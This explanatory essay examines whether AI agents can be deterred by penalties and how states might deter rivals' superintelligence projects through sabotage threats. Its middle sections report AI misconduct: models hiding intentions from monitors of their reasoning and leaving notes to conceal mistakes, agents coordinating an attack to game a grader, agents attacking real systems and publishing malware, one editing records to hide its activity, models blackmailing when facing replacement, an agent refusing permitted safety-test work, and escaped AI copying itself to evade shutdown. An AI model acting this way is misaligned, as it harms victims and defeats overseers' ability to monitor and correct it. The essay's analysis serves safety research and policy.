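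However, an agent's calculation includes a sanction only if someone puts it there. Nerantzi and Sartor would make the companies that deploy agents responsible for this, but a company that wants more profit has a reason to understate the expected sanction. If it sets the chance of detection at 5 per cent in its trading agent, manipulation is worth 4.9 units even with the sanction of 100, and the agent goes ahead. A regulator would therefore have to inspect the agents or penalise companies that set them up badly. In practice, the law would be deterring the company that programs the agent.

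### What an agent has to lose

Employers and shareholders influence the people who work for them with bonuses, fines and the threat of dismissal. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that these methods carry over to AI agents, which do not by default value money or freedom. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever someone programs them to maximise. Many failures also have nothing to do with motives. If a customer service agent gives wrong information because it has never encountered a similar question, a penalty will not give it the knowledge it lacked.

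Developers could try to build agents that do care about such things, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent with its own money might put its savings ahead of its customer's interests. The philosopher Matthew Oliver has pointed out that this would create the conflicts of interest that the law on human agents tries to solve. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off, which would weaken one of the main ways of stopping it from doing harm.

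The *machina economicissima* avoids the first of these problems because it has no interests apart from its user's. But the threat is then limited to what the user can lose. If the trading agent's user has only 30 units, a 20 per cent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 6, which is less than the 7.6 that manipulation gains over honest trading. The agent therefore manipulates the market. This is the judgment-proof problem again, since the user could never pay the full fine.

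The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach the opposite conclusion to Kolt's. They argue that a threat works only on someone with something to lose, and that the law should therefore give AI systems some rights, such as the right to own property. In the trading example, an agent would need more than 38 units of its own before the threat of losing them could keep it honest. This proposal makes most sense for a system that already has its own goals, since property would give it a lawful way to pursue them. For a system without such goals, developers would first have to create the interests that Kolt warns about. Property would also give a dangerous system the means to do more harm.

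Abbott and Sarch agree that current AI systems will probably not respond to punishment, but they argue that punishing an AI could still deter people. If a court orders an AI destroyed, its owner loses the income from it, so owners and developers have a reason to take more care. Victims might also find some satisfaction in seeing the law condemn what happened to them.

Abbott and Sarch do not think this is enough to justify punishing AI, though. The idea is coherent, because the law already punishes corporations, which have no minds of their own either. But punishment must also be better than the alternatives, and punishing AI would require radical changes to the law. It could also confuse people about what AI systems are and lead to demands to give them rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

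The deterrent effect on owners is little reason to destroy an AI agent, because a court could fine the owner instead. If an agent earns its owner $10,000 a day and a replacement takes five days to set up, destroying the agent is equivalent to a $50,000 fine.

### Penalties in training

Nerantzi and Sartor model an agent with an explicit utility function, a list of outcomes and their scores, to which someone can add a sanction. Most current AI agents run on language models, which have no such list. Developers influence their behaviour mainly through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

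To deter a model, a threat has to change its behaviour without changing its parameters. The model behaves differently because someone has told it what will happen if it breaks a rule. A penalty in training is a low score for something the model has already done. It is not deterrence, because it can change the model's later behaviour even if the model never anticipated the penalty.

A model in training might also behave well because it predicts that bad behaviour will lead to retraining. That would be deterrence, and the good behaviour might stop when nobody was grading it.

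The arithmetic of the trading example also applies to training, where the agent doesn't have to calculate anything. Over thousands of attempts, open manipulation scores −10.4 on average and honest trading scores 2, so training reinforces honest trading. But suppose the agent can also hide its manipulation, which lowers its score by 1 unit and reduces the chance of detection to 5 per cent.

| Strategy | Average score without a sanction | Average score with a sanction of 100 |
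|---|---|---|
| Honest trading | 2 | 2 |
| Open manipulation | 9.6 | −10.4 |
| Hidden manipulation | 8.9 | 3.9 |

Without the sanction, open manipulation scores best. With it, hidden manipulation does, so the penalty trains the agent to hide its manipulation. Honest trading would score best only if the sanction were above 138.

Developers have seen something similar in real models. Many models write out their reasoning in a trace that monitors can search for signs of misbehaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised models for "bad thoughts" in their traces, and the models hid their intentions and continued to misbehave. Anthropic found that exposing the reasoning of one line of models to grading in several training runs had "substantially damaged" the ability to monitor that reasoning. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, compare these results with what criminologists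 call restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to the threat of punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping.

Lemieux and Abouzeid think the comparison between people and models is a warning for Nerantzi and Sartor, though they do not claim that the same mechanism operates in both. If a training penalty is the only way to sanction an agent, the agent may learn to evade detection unless developers keep the behaviour they penalise separate from the signals they monitor. For example, a developer could grade only the finished work and use the reasoning trace only to look for problems.

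Rewards can also teach concealment. During the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some copies of the model left themselves notes with instructions to conceal mistakes. OpenAI hypothesizes that deceptive answers had earned higher scores. OpenAI's monitor, which covered only a fifth of the samples, caught the problem six weeks later.

### The incidents of 2026

Lemieux and Abouzeid of Georgetown University coded 18 incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke rules. They call the agents "deviant" rather than criminal because crime implies intent, which they do not attribute to machines. They included only incidents with a public first-hand source, such as a developer's disclosure or a victim's account, and left out cases where a person had directed the misuse.

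Two researchers rated how certain it was that an AI agent had acted in each incident, and separately how certain anyone could be about why. They also recorded whether someone had authorised the action, who could see it, whether a human could have overruled it at the time, whether it stayed within the task, whether the agent concealed it, and who, if anyone, it harmed. They coded the incidents independently and then resolved their disagreements. Finally, they compared the incidents with eleven families of criminological theory.

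The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face in July. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, used an internal software store as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. People had built the test and set the tasks, but nobody directed the attack.

In four incidents, Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during exercises in which they were supposed to attack only practice targets. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 systems installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

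Lemieux and Abouzeid found nothing in these incidents that matched classical deterrence, which requires an offender who anticipates a sanction. Theories in which offenders weigh gains against losses fitted partly. The agents compared options and changed tactics when one failed, but the losses fell on the developers and victims rather than the agents. Theories of opportunity, which explain crime by the presence of a target and the absence of anyone able to protect it, fitted best. Motives play little part in these theories, so applying them requires few assumptions about what goes on inside a machine.

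The 18 incidents don't show that threats against AI agents fail. The paper describes no case in which someone warned an agent of a penalty and it went ahead anyway, so the incidents don't test whether threats work. The paper also covers only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, and it would have had no incident to record if a warning had kept an agent within the rules.

One detail of the Hugging Face attack suggests that threats might deter AI agents. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task. According to their reasoning traces, they believed the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method, which it did not. If the traces are accurate, the agents acted on a consequence they expected, even though they were wrong about it. They might also respond to the prospect of a penalty.

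Others interpret the agents' motives differently. Hugging Face's investigators concluded that an agent had apparently been looking for the answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents most often joined out of curiosity about the scorer, which they hoped to trick. Reasoning traces can't establish the agents' motives, because a model's stated reasons may not have caused its behaviour. In July, Anthropic treated its own incidents mainly as an operational failure, partly because the models had written in their traces that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

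### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote the only report in the collection that shows how often agents followed the rules as well as broke them. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 cybersecurity tests with internet access deliberately switched on. It had also switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber requests, so the conditions differed from ordinary use.

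Ten of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, contained 19 actions that the institute had not authorised. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two across its 35. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to try to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent, it edited the record of its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless.

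So the agent did respond to the risk of exposure, but by hiding the evidence. It may not have feared a penalty. According to the institute, the agent was trying to complete its assigned task, and exposure would have got in the way. A threat to end the task therefore has some force even against an agent that values only finishing it.

The threat of being stopped does not deter an agent that has no honest way to finish its task and gains nothing by reporting this. Suppose finishing is worth 10 units and an illegal route offers an even chance of finishing without being stopped. The illegal route is then worth 5 units, while following the rules is worth nothing. If the agent instead gets 6 units for reporting that the task is impossible, breaking the rules becomes the worse choice.

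Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were in roughly this position. Their test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93 per cent of the discussion on the message board was about those 198. Some of the institute's agents also had faulty instructions that left them with no permitted solution, although others broke the rules even with correct instructions. OpenAI now rewards models for stopping safely, which gives an agent something to lose without giving it money or a fear of being switched off.

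### Agents that refused

Some agents declined to take part in the Hugging Face attack. One wrote on the message board that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't". Others joined even though they had written in their traces that the attack was outside the scope of their task. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, but the remaining 500 or so should not all be counted as refusing on principle.

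In one of Anthropic's exercises, an internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in a similar situation, and in its trace it treated its ability to reach the company's systems as permission to attack them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with added signs that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often.

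These agents were responding to information about what they were allowed to do, and nobody had threatened them. Hart similarly observed that most people obey the law without comparing the penalty with the gain. To the extent that models behave this way, clear rules may achieve more than sanctions. But a model can also refuse work that its developer wants done. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers wanted new ways for models to misbehave for a safety test, and an agent declined to invent them. Later agents that read its notes also declined, and nobody noticed for three days.

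### Testing a threat

An experiment could test directly whether a model responds to threats. Researchers would give the model the same task many times, with a tempting way to break a rule, and vary only the penalty and the inspection rate they told it to expect. They might say that it would lose either 10 or 100 points for a violation, and that they would inspect either 5 or 50 per cent of the runs.

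| Stated penalty | Stated chance of inspection | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 per cent | 0.5 points |
| 10 points | 50 per cent | 5 points |
| 100 points | 5 per cent | 5 points |
| 100 points | 50 per cent | 50 points |

If the model weighed risks as Becker's risk-neutral offender does, it would break the rule about equally often in the two middle conditions and least often in the last. If it responded mainly to the risk of being caught, as human offenders seem to, it would break the rule less often in the second condition than in the third. Researchers would also need runs in which they stated the rule but no penalty. If violations were just as rare in those runs, the model would be following the rule and the threat would have no additional effect.

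The experiments that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe did not test deterrence directly. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests that the model is somewhat sensitive to who is watching, but the finding concerns what it admitted, not whether it would break a rule. In a 2025 study of simulated companies, Lynch and colleagues found that models facing replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked information. Replacement was not a penalty for breaking a rule, so this was not a test of deterrence, but the result suggests that threatening a model can make its behaviour worse.

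Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In one simulated scenario, this possibility appeared in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12 of 20 runs. A model that breaks no rules under a stated threat might be responding to the threat, or to signs that the situation is artificial. Researchers would have to make the scenario realistic and check whether the threat had the same effect in runs where the model showed no sign of suspecting a test.

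### An AI that nobody controls

All these experiments assume that people can still inspect the model and switch it off. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, considers an AI that has escaped human control and argues that deterrence might not make sense against it. Deterrence requires an adversary to recognise a threat, weigh the costs and change its behaviour, and a powerful AI might not share the incentives that make people do this. If it could copy itself and secure its own computing power, economic sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might have little effect.

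Generous and colleagues describe the escaped AI as self-preserving, so it would have something to lose, but a threat to destroy it would be hard to make believable. Suppose defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding and shutting down each copy, independently of the others. Their chance of shutting down every copy is about 90 per cent if there are 10, but below 1 in 20,000 if there are 1,000. A system that could make so many copies would have little reason to fear destruction, however much it valued its survival.

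A threat might still deter an AI system that had not yet copied itself, but it would also give the system a reason to hurry, as the prospect of police raids did for Aum Shinrikyo's leaders.

Generous and colleagues recommend watching for signs of such systems, preparing specialist teams to respond, and keeping defensive plans secret. They point out that developers currently train models on public descriptions of how to detect malicious behaviour, which they compare to giving an enemy one's war plans. But deterrence requires an offender to know that detection is likely. A developer can combine secrecy with deterrence by telling a model that its behaviour is monitored without revealing how.

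### When shutdown is a punishment

OpenAI now requires its security staff to pause an agent's suspicious activity if they cannot clear it within 30 minutes. The pause is a form of incapacitation, and staff do not have to show that the agent broke a rule. It should end once they establish that the activity is harmless.

The same pause would be a sanction if OpenAI tried to influence its agents by telling them in advance that breaking a rule would lead to a pause. To keep the threat credible, OpenAI would then need to pause agents that had broken the rule even if they no longer posed any danger. Deterrence and incapacitation may also call for pauses of different lengths. An agent made dangerous by a faulty instruction could return to work as soon as someone corrected the instruction, whereas a deterrent pause would have to last long enough to outweigh what the agent gained by breaking the rule.

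Using shutdown to deter AI agents can also make it less reliable as a way to incapacitate them. The threat deters an agent only if the agent wants to avoid being shut down, and a developer that trained its agents to want this would make them harder to shut down when the threat failed. That seems a bad tradeoff as long as people control the off switch.

Shutting down an AI agent can deter its developer even if the agent does not mind being shut down. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign AI systems no duty to prevent harm, because the systems do not control the conditions that produce their behaviour. Developers choose the tasks, permissions and monitoring, so on this view every measure aimed at a model imposes a duty on its developer. A government that orders a company to withdraw a dangerous agent removes the agent's ability to do harm and gives other companies a reason to supervise their own agents.

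### If AI systems have moral standing

Nerantzi and Sartor can dismiss Hegel's complaint about treating people like dogs only because they assume AI agents have no moral rights. Something has moral standing if what happens to it matters for its own sake, as it does for people and, most would say, for dogs. If some AI systems had moral standing, both deterring and incapacitating them would be harder to justify.

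In Becker's formula for the social loss from crime, fines add almost nothing to the loss and prison adds a lot. A sanction of 100 units in an agent's utility function also adds almost nothing, because it is only a number. If carrying out the sanction made the agent suffer, that suffering would have to count as part of the loss. Suppose a developer runs a million such agents, one in a thousand breaks the rules despite the threat, and the developer catches and punishes a fifth of those. The developer would then make 200 agents suffer, partly to deter the rest. Bronsther's objection to using people as a means would apply to these agents too.

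When an AI system runs as many copies, it is hard to say which of them deserve punishment for an offence. If a thousand agents run on the same model and one breaks into a network, the other 999 have the same parameters and might have done the same in its place. Retraining or deleting the model would affect all of them. Punishing a thousand people for one person's offence would be collective punishment, but it is unclear whether a thousand copies of one model are a thousand individuals or one.

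A being can also have moral standing without being open to blame. Infants can act intentionally and can suffer, but they cannot yet respond to moral reasons, so nobody thinks they deserve punishment. An AI system might be in a similar position. People could then wrong it by treating it harshly, and could never justify this by calling it guilty, but they could still restrain it to protect others, as in a quarantine.

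The limits that Ashworth and Zedner set for detention would then make sense for AI systems too, including the preference for the mildest measure that works. Withdrawing one permission is milder than pausing the whole agent, and pausing it while keeping its parameters is milder than deleting them, because the developer can reverse a mistaken pause.

There is no agreed test for whether an AI system can suffer, so developers have a moral reason as well as a practical one not to build agents that fear punishment. If an agent has no interest in money, freedom or survival, taking them away probably does it no harm. Giving it those interests to make threats work would create a new way to hurt it.

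## Deterrence between states over advanced AI

Unlike an AI agent, which may have nothing to lose, a state always has territory, cities and its own survival to protect, so other states can threaten it. But no court has the authority to fine or imprison a government, so a state that wants to stop a rival from building a dangerous AI system has to make the threat itself and be ready to carry it out.

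### Punishment, denial and prevention

Strategists distinguish two ways of deterring an attack. The distinction comes from the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, whose *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) tried to bring deterrence and defence into one theory. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to make the attacker suffer, even if the attack succeeds. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack will fail. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives economic sanctions as an example of punishment and arming an ally as an example of denial. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI.)

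Prison deters bank robbers by punishment, and a vault they cannot open deters them by denial. In Becker's terms, punishment raises the penalty, while denial lowers the chance of success. Denial is also close to incapacitation, because the vault stops robbers who are not deterred.

A state that doubts its threats will deter a rival can strike first. Pre-emption means striking a rival that is about to attack, while prevention means striking a rival before it gains a capability it might use later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China was not about to attack, so this would have been prevention. Prevention requires evidence only of what a rival will be able to do, not of an imminent attack. Like preventive detention, it may therefore target someone who would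 have done no harm.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They describe a standoff over superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

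Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before a state finishes building a superintelligence, because their survival would be at risk whether or not that state could control it. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence might be able to find every enemy submarine, shoot down every missile or destroy another country's infrastructure. A state that lost control of one could bring disaster on everyone.

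The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. If the leading country were six months ahead when the recursion started, and its rival continued at the ordinary pace, the lead would grow to nine and a half years after one year.

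The rival threatens to disable the project, by steps of increasing severity:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- secretly stealing a model's parameters, degrading its training or making its chips fail
- openly attacking data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons
- bombing data centres or power plants
- attacking many data centres at once, or threatening assets that have nothing to do with AI

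Each side holds back because it expects to lose its project if it goes ahead. Neither side can easily protect its project. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction or recruit someone who works there.

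*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states already deter one another from building destabilising AI, but that governments should make this standoff safer. It recommends that each government make clear which steps it would take and in what order, and that data centres be built far from cities. It also suggests that inspectors, which might be AI systems, could confirm that a site is being used to run ordinary services, not to build a destabilising new model.

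MAIM combines deterrence and incapacitation more closely than criminal law does. The threat may persuade a rival not to start a recursion, and if it fails, carrying it out disables the project, whereas imprisoning a robber does not undo the robbery. Because a capability triggers the threat, the state making it does not have to show that its rival means harm. To stop terrorists and small pariah states, which are less predictable, Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on denying them the means, by tracking AI chips, guarding model parameters and building safeguards into models.

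A threat of sabotage is also easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war. In the game of Chicken, a standard model of nuclear crises, a clash is the worst outcome for both sides, so a rational state would give way rather than carry out its threat. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* points out that the classical theory can therefore explain the long peace only by treating states as rational when others deter them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. By contrast, a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's data centre would gain from carrying out its threat, at least if the rival does not retaliate.

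*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, makes a similar distinction. It says that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM is "AI preemption", and compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This would usually be called prevention rather than preemption, unless one accepts the paper's view that a rival's sole control of superintelligence would be an imminent threat in itself.

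### Whether states weigh threats

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM, like its nuclear counterpart, requires rational actors. In 1989, the journal *World Politics* published a debate about whether states behave rationally enough for deterrence theory to work.

Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended the theory in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989). They argued that a state refrains from attacking if it expects attacking to leave it worse off than the status quo would, given its own estimates of its losses in a war, its chance of winning and the chance that the defender will fight back. Becker's offender makes much the same comparison. Achen and Snidal disagreed about whether leaders actually make these calculations, but thought it didn't matter as long as leaders behaved as if they did.

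Critics of deterrence theory had studied historical crises and found many in which threats failed. Achen and Snidal replied that these tests were too biased to be useful. A threat that works well often prevents the crisis, so a sample of crises misses it, just as a survey of convicted offenders misses the people the law deterred. Studies also classified the same crisis differently. One counted the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island that Taiwan held and China shelled, as a success for deterrence, another counted it as a failure, and a third left it out.

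Fearon (2002) later argued that both sides had overlooked how states choose their disputes. A state that challenges a firmly committed defender has probably already taken resistance into account. In the crises that do occur, threats therefore tend to fail where they are relatively most credible. If this holds for AI, repeating a threat of sabotage would be unlikely to stop a government that started a superintelligence project after its rivals had clearly made that threat.

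In *Rational Deterrence*, Robert Jervis accepted that some of the case studies fit some rational theories, but thought that many did not, because governments often choose poor policies and behave inconsistently. He added that the theory does not specify what a government wants or believes. For example, a perfectly rational Chinese government would have no reason to sabotage an American project if it thought that language models could never become superintelligent. Doubts about language models' potential to do so seem to be more common among influential people in China than in the United States, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

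Governments also misjudge one another, and Jervis's *War and Misperception* (1988) contrasts two ways they do so. In the first, which he associates with the First World War, states exaggerate each other's hostility and rely on threats when concessions might have worked. In the second, which he associates with the Second World War, aggressors underestimate how willing others are to fight. Firm threats help in the second case but make the first worse. A government watching a rival build an enormous data centre cannot easily tell which case it faces.

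Lebow and Stein, in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, list four assumptions that deterrence theories generally make about a state that might start a conflict:

- It pursues its aims rationally.
- It takes risks to make gains.
- Domestic politics does not constrain it.
- It knows whether it is the challenger or the defender.

In the case studies, Lebow and Stein found that challengers who take risks and seek gains are fairly uncommon, and that leaders sometimes calculate as deterrence theory predicts but then do something else.

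The assumption about domestic politics is doubtful for AI because, as Delaney notes, private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. To work, a Chinese threat to the White House has to change what a company in California does. Outsiders may also misread the arguments inside a government. Jervis cites studies of the war between Japan and the United States that describe opportunities lost because one country did not understand the struggle between factions in the other.

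Identifying the challenger is no easier. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the aggression and sabotage is self-defence. Two governments could easily hold these opposing views of the same project, and each would then expect the other to back down.

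States can still respond to threats without being perfectly rational, as can the offenders in Becker's model. But Faris (2025) warns in *Tailoring Deterrence* that relying on a generic rational actor is prone to failure, because leaderships differ in how they make decisions. Most writing about MAIM treats China and the United States as interchangeable players, which makes the theory easier to explain but is a poor basis for predicting what either would do.

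### Red lines and what a rival can see

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to detect when the line is crossed and explain it clearly beforehand. That state must also be able and willing to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the rival's gain from crossing the line, and the rival must respond to incentives.

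MIRI thinks the red line is MAIM's main weakness. Fully automated AI research is a very late point to react, and developers approach it gradually. A company might let AI systems do 30 per cent of its research this year, 35 per cent a few months later and so on, and no single step would seem worth a war. A company can also get closer to automated research without aiming for it, since a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict these abilities, and a model can gain more of them after its initial training.

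Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves would be a clear enough line. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have said that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their positions through regular talks, and minor sabotage would also show a rival that it had gone too far.

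The power grid example is only partly convincing, because a country can tell when its own power fails but has no such signal when a foreign company automates more of its research. Uncertainty about whether anything has happened is a bigger problem for deterrence than vagueness about how severe an attack must be to trigger a response.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but would get them only after the threat had worked. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could start with espionage, since security at most AI companies is lax. They add that in most forecasts, recursive self-improvement takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

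Delays in detection matter more when research is fast. If research runs at ten times the ordinary pace, a rival that takes three months to detect a recursion gives the leader two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress. Developers may be slow to notice trouble, as OpenAI was with its model's notes about concealing mistakes, and a foreign intelligence service would know much less than they do.

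MIRI proposes drawing the line earlier, when advanced chips are made or when large numbers of them are gathered in data centres. Data centres are visible by satellite, and a rival would have years to act. Like any broad ban, such an early restriction would also stop harmless systems, and MIRI accepts that the world would have to wait for some of AI's benefits.

### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can stop a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference, return to an earlier saved version and carry on. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not halt them.

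Threatening to slow a project may not be enough to deter a state from pursuing it. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose a government values sole control of a superintelligence at 100 and the present balance of power at 20, and a failed attempt would waste 10. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 11 per cent, so sabotage has to work about nine times in ten to deter the government. If the rival would also punish a failed attempt by destroying other assets worth 40, sabotage has to work only about 62 per cent of the time. MIRI therefore expects MAIM to need punishment as well as denial, which would make it more dangerous.

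Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that insists on building superintelligence. If its rivals reserve their heaviest sabotage for the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the state has a reason to choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. And if it refused all inspections and negotiations, other governments would know what it intended. This claim is more modest than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where states had to assume that rivals would disable their projects before completion.

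In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even successful sabotage could hold back AI permanently. Bombing a data centre does not destroy better algorithms or stop chips from improving. As training becomes cheaper and easier to spread across many sites, developers will eventually be able to build AI more capable than today's best without a large data centre for anyone to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM would hold for some years, until governments could agree on something more stable.

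A state could also protect its project, and Delaney considers hardened underground sites and training across many locations. But he notes that AI computing power is currently very centralised and that moving it would take time and money. A rival could claim to have planted hidden code in a model, and even if the claim were false, the military might hesitate to rely on the model.

Delaney also concludes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of computer security, because rivals could then neither watch a project nor disable it quietly. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues want the same companies to keep their models' parameters away from terrorists. A company might keep out a terrorist group but not a foreign intelligence service. For MAIM to keep working, it would then have to stop improving its defences, which few companies would want to do once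 they knew that spies were getting in.

### The risk of war

If cyberattacks and insiders no longer work, the threat depends on missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a government might then fire on a site where it mistakenly believes its rival is training its most advanced model. It could make this mistake if, for example, the rival has started to hide its work. They add that MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it, and there may always be one that doesn't know about it.

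Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence, not from MAIM. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack even if nobody had published a theory of sabotage. If the steps of escalation are known in advance, they say, a government can show its alarm through a minor cyberattack and give its rival time to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing also raises the risk of nuclear war, but they cannot say whether it does so more than deterrence.

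The reply is persuasive if governments would sabotage each other's projects anyway. If they would not, convincing them that sabotage is legitimate could lead them to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more accepting of such attacks as the dangers of superintelligence become clearer, so the theory might help bring about the behaviour it describes.

Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM would slow AI development, which he gets by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

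The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That need not mean nuclear war, but it is a large risk for a 25 per cent chance of success. The estimates are one researcher's judgement and could easily be wrong. Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree about whether MAIM is desirable, depending on how bad they think a nuclear war would be and how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe.

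### Reassuring a rival

A government that did not fear for its survival would have less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could earn some of that trust by showing that it would not use powerful AI to destroy other states, even if it could.

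A public promise helps only if the government would suffer for breaking it, for example by losing its reputation. But a country that had become much stronger than all the others might no longer care what they thought. Spending money to show good faith has a different flaw, because a government that secretly planned to dominate would gladly spend the same amount while it waited. Even a sincere government may change its mind or lose an election.

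Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", by which a state would give up the means of destroying its rivals. One kind would limit capability, with the United States building only AI systems that could not design revolutionary weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Another would limit propensity, so that systems with those abilities would refuse to use them against other countries, even if the American government asked. For instance, developers could write respect for national sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that describes how it should behave.

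Other governments would find either guarantee hard to check. They would have to examine the AI systems they knew about and check that there were no secret ones, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Retraining can remove a model's refusals, so a finding that a system had a peaceful propensity might be out of date within a week. Even with some capabilities removed, an AI system that is good at science in general could still contribute to new weapons. A system might also help build a successor that the guarantee did not cover.

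Patell and Guest think that partial reassurance could still be enough, because a rival would be unsure how much danger it faced. Suppose a government sees an even chance that AI could give any country a decisive military advantage, an even chance that the United States would get it, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then destroy its rivals. The combined risk of destruction is 15 per cent. If the government would go to war over any risk above 10 per cent, the United States could avoid war by lowering only the last figure, from 60 to 40 per cent. Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures that would each be too weak alone, including sovereignty clauses in model specifications, rules on how officials use the most powerful systems, and regular diplomacy, which would also show whether the reassurance was working.
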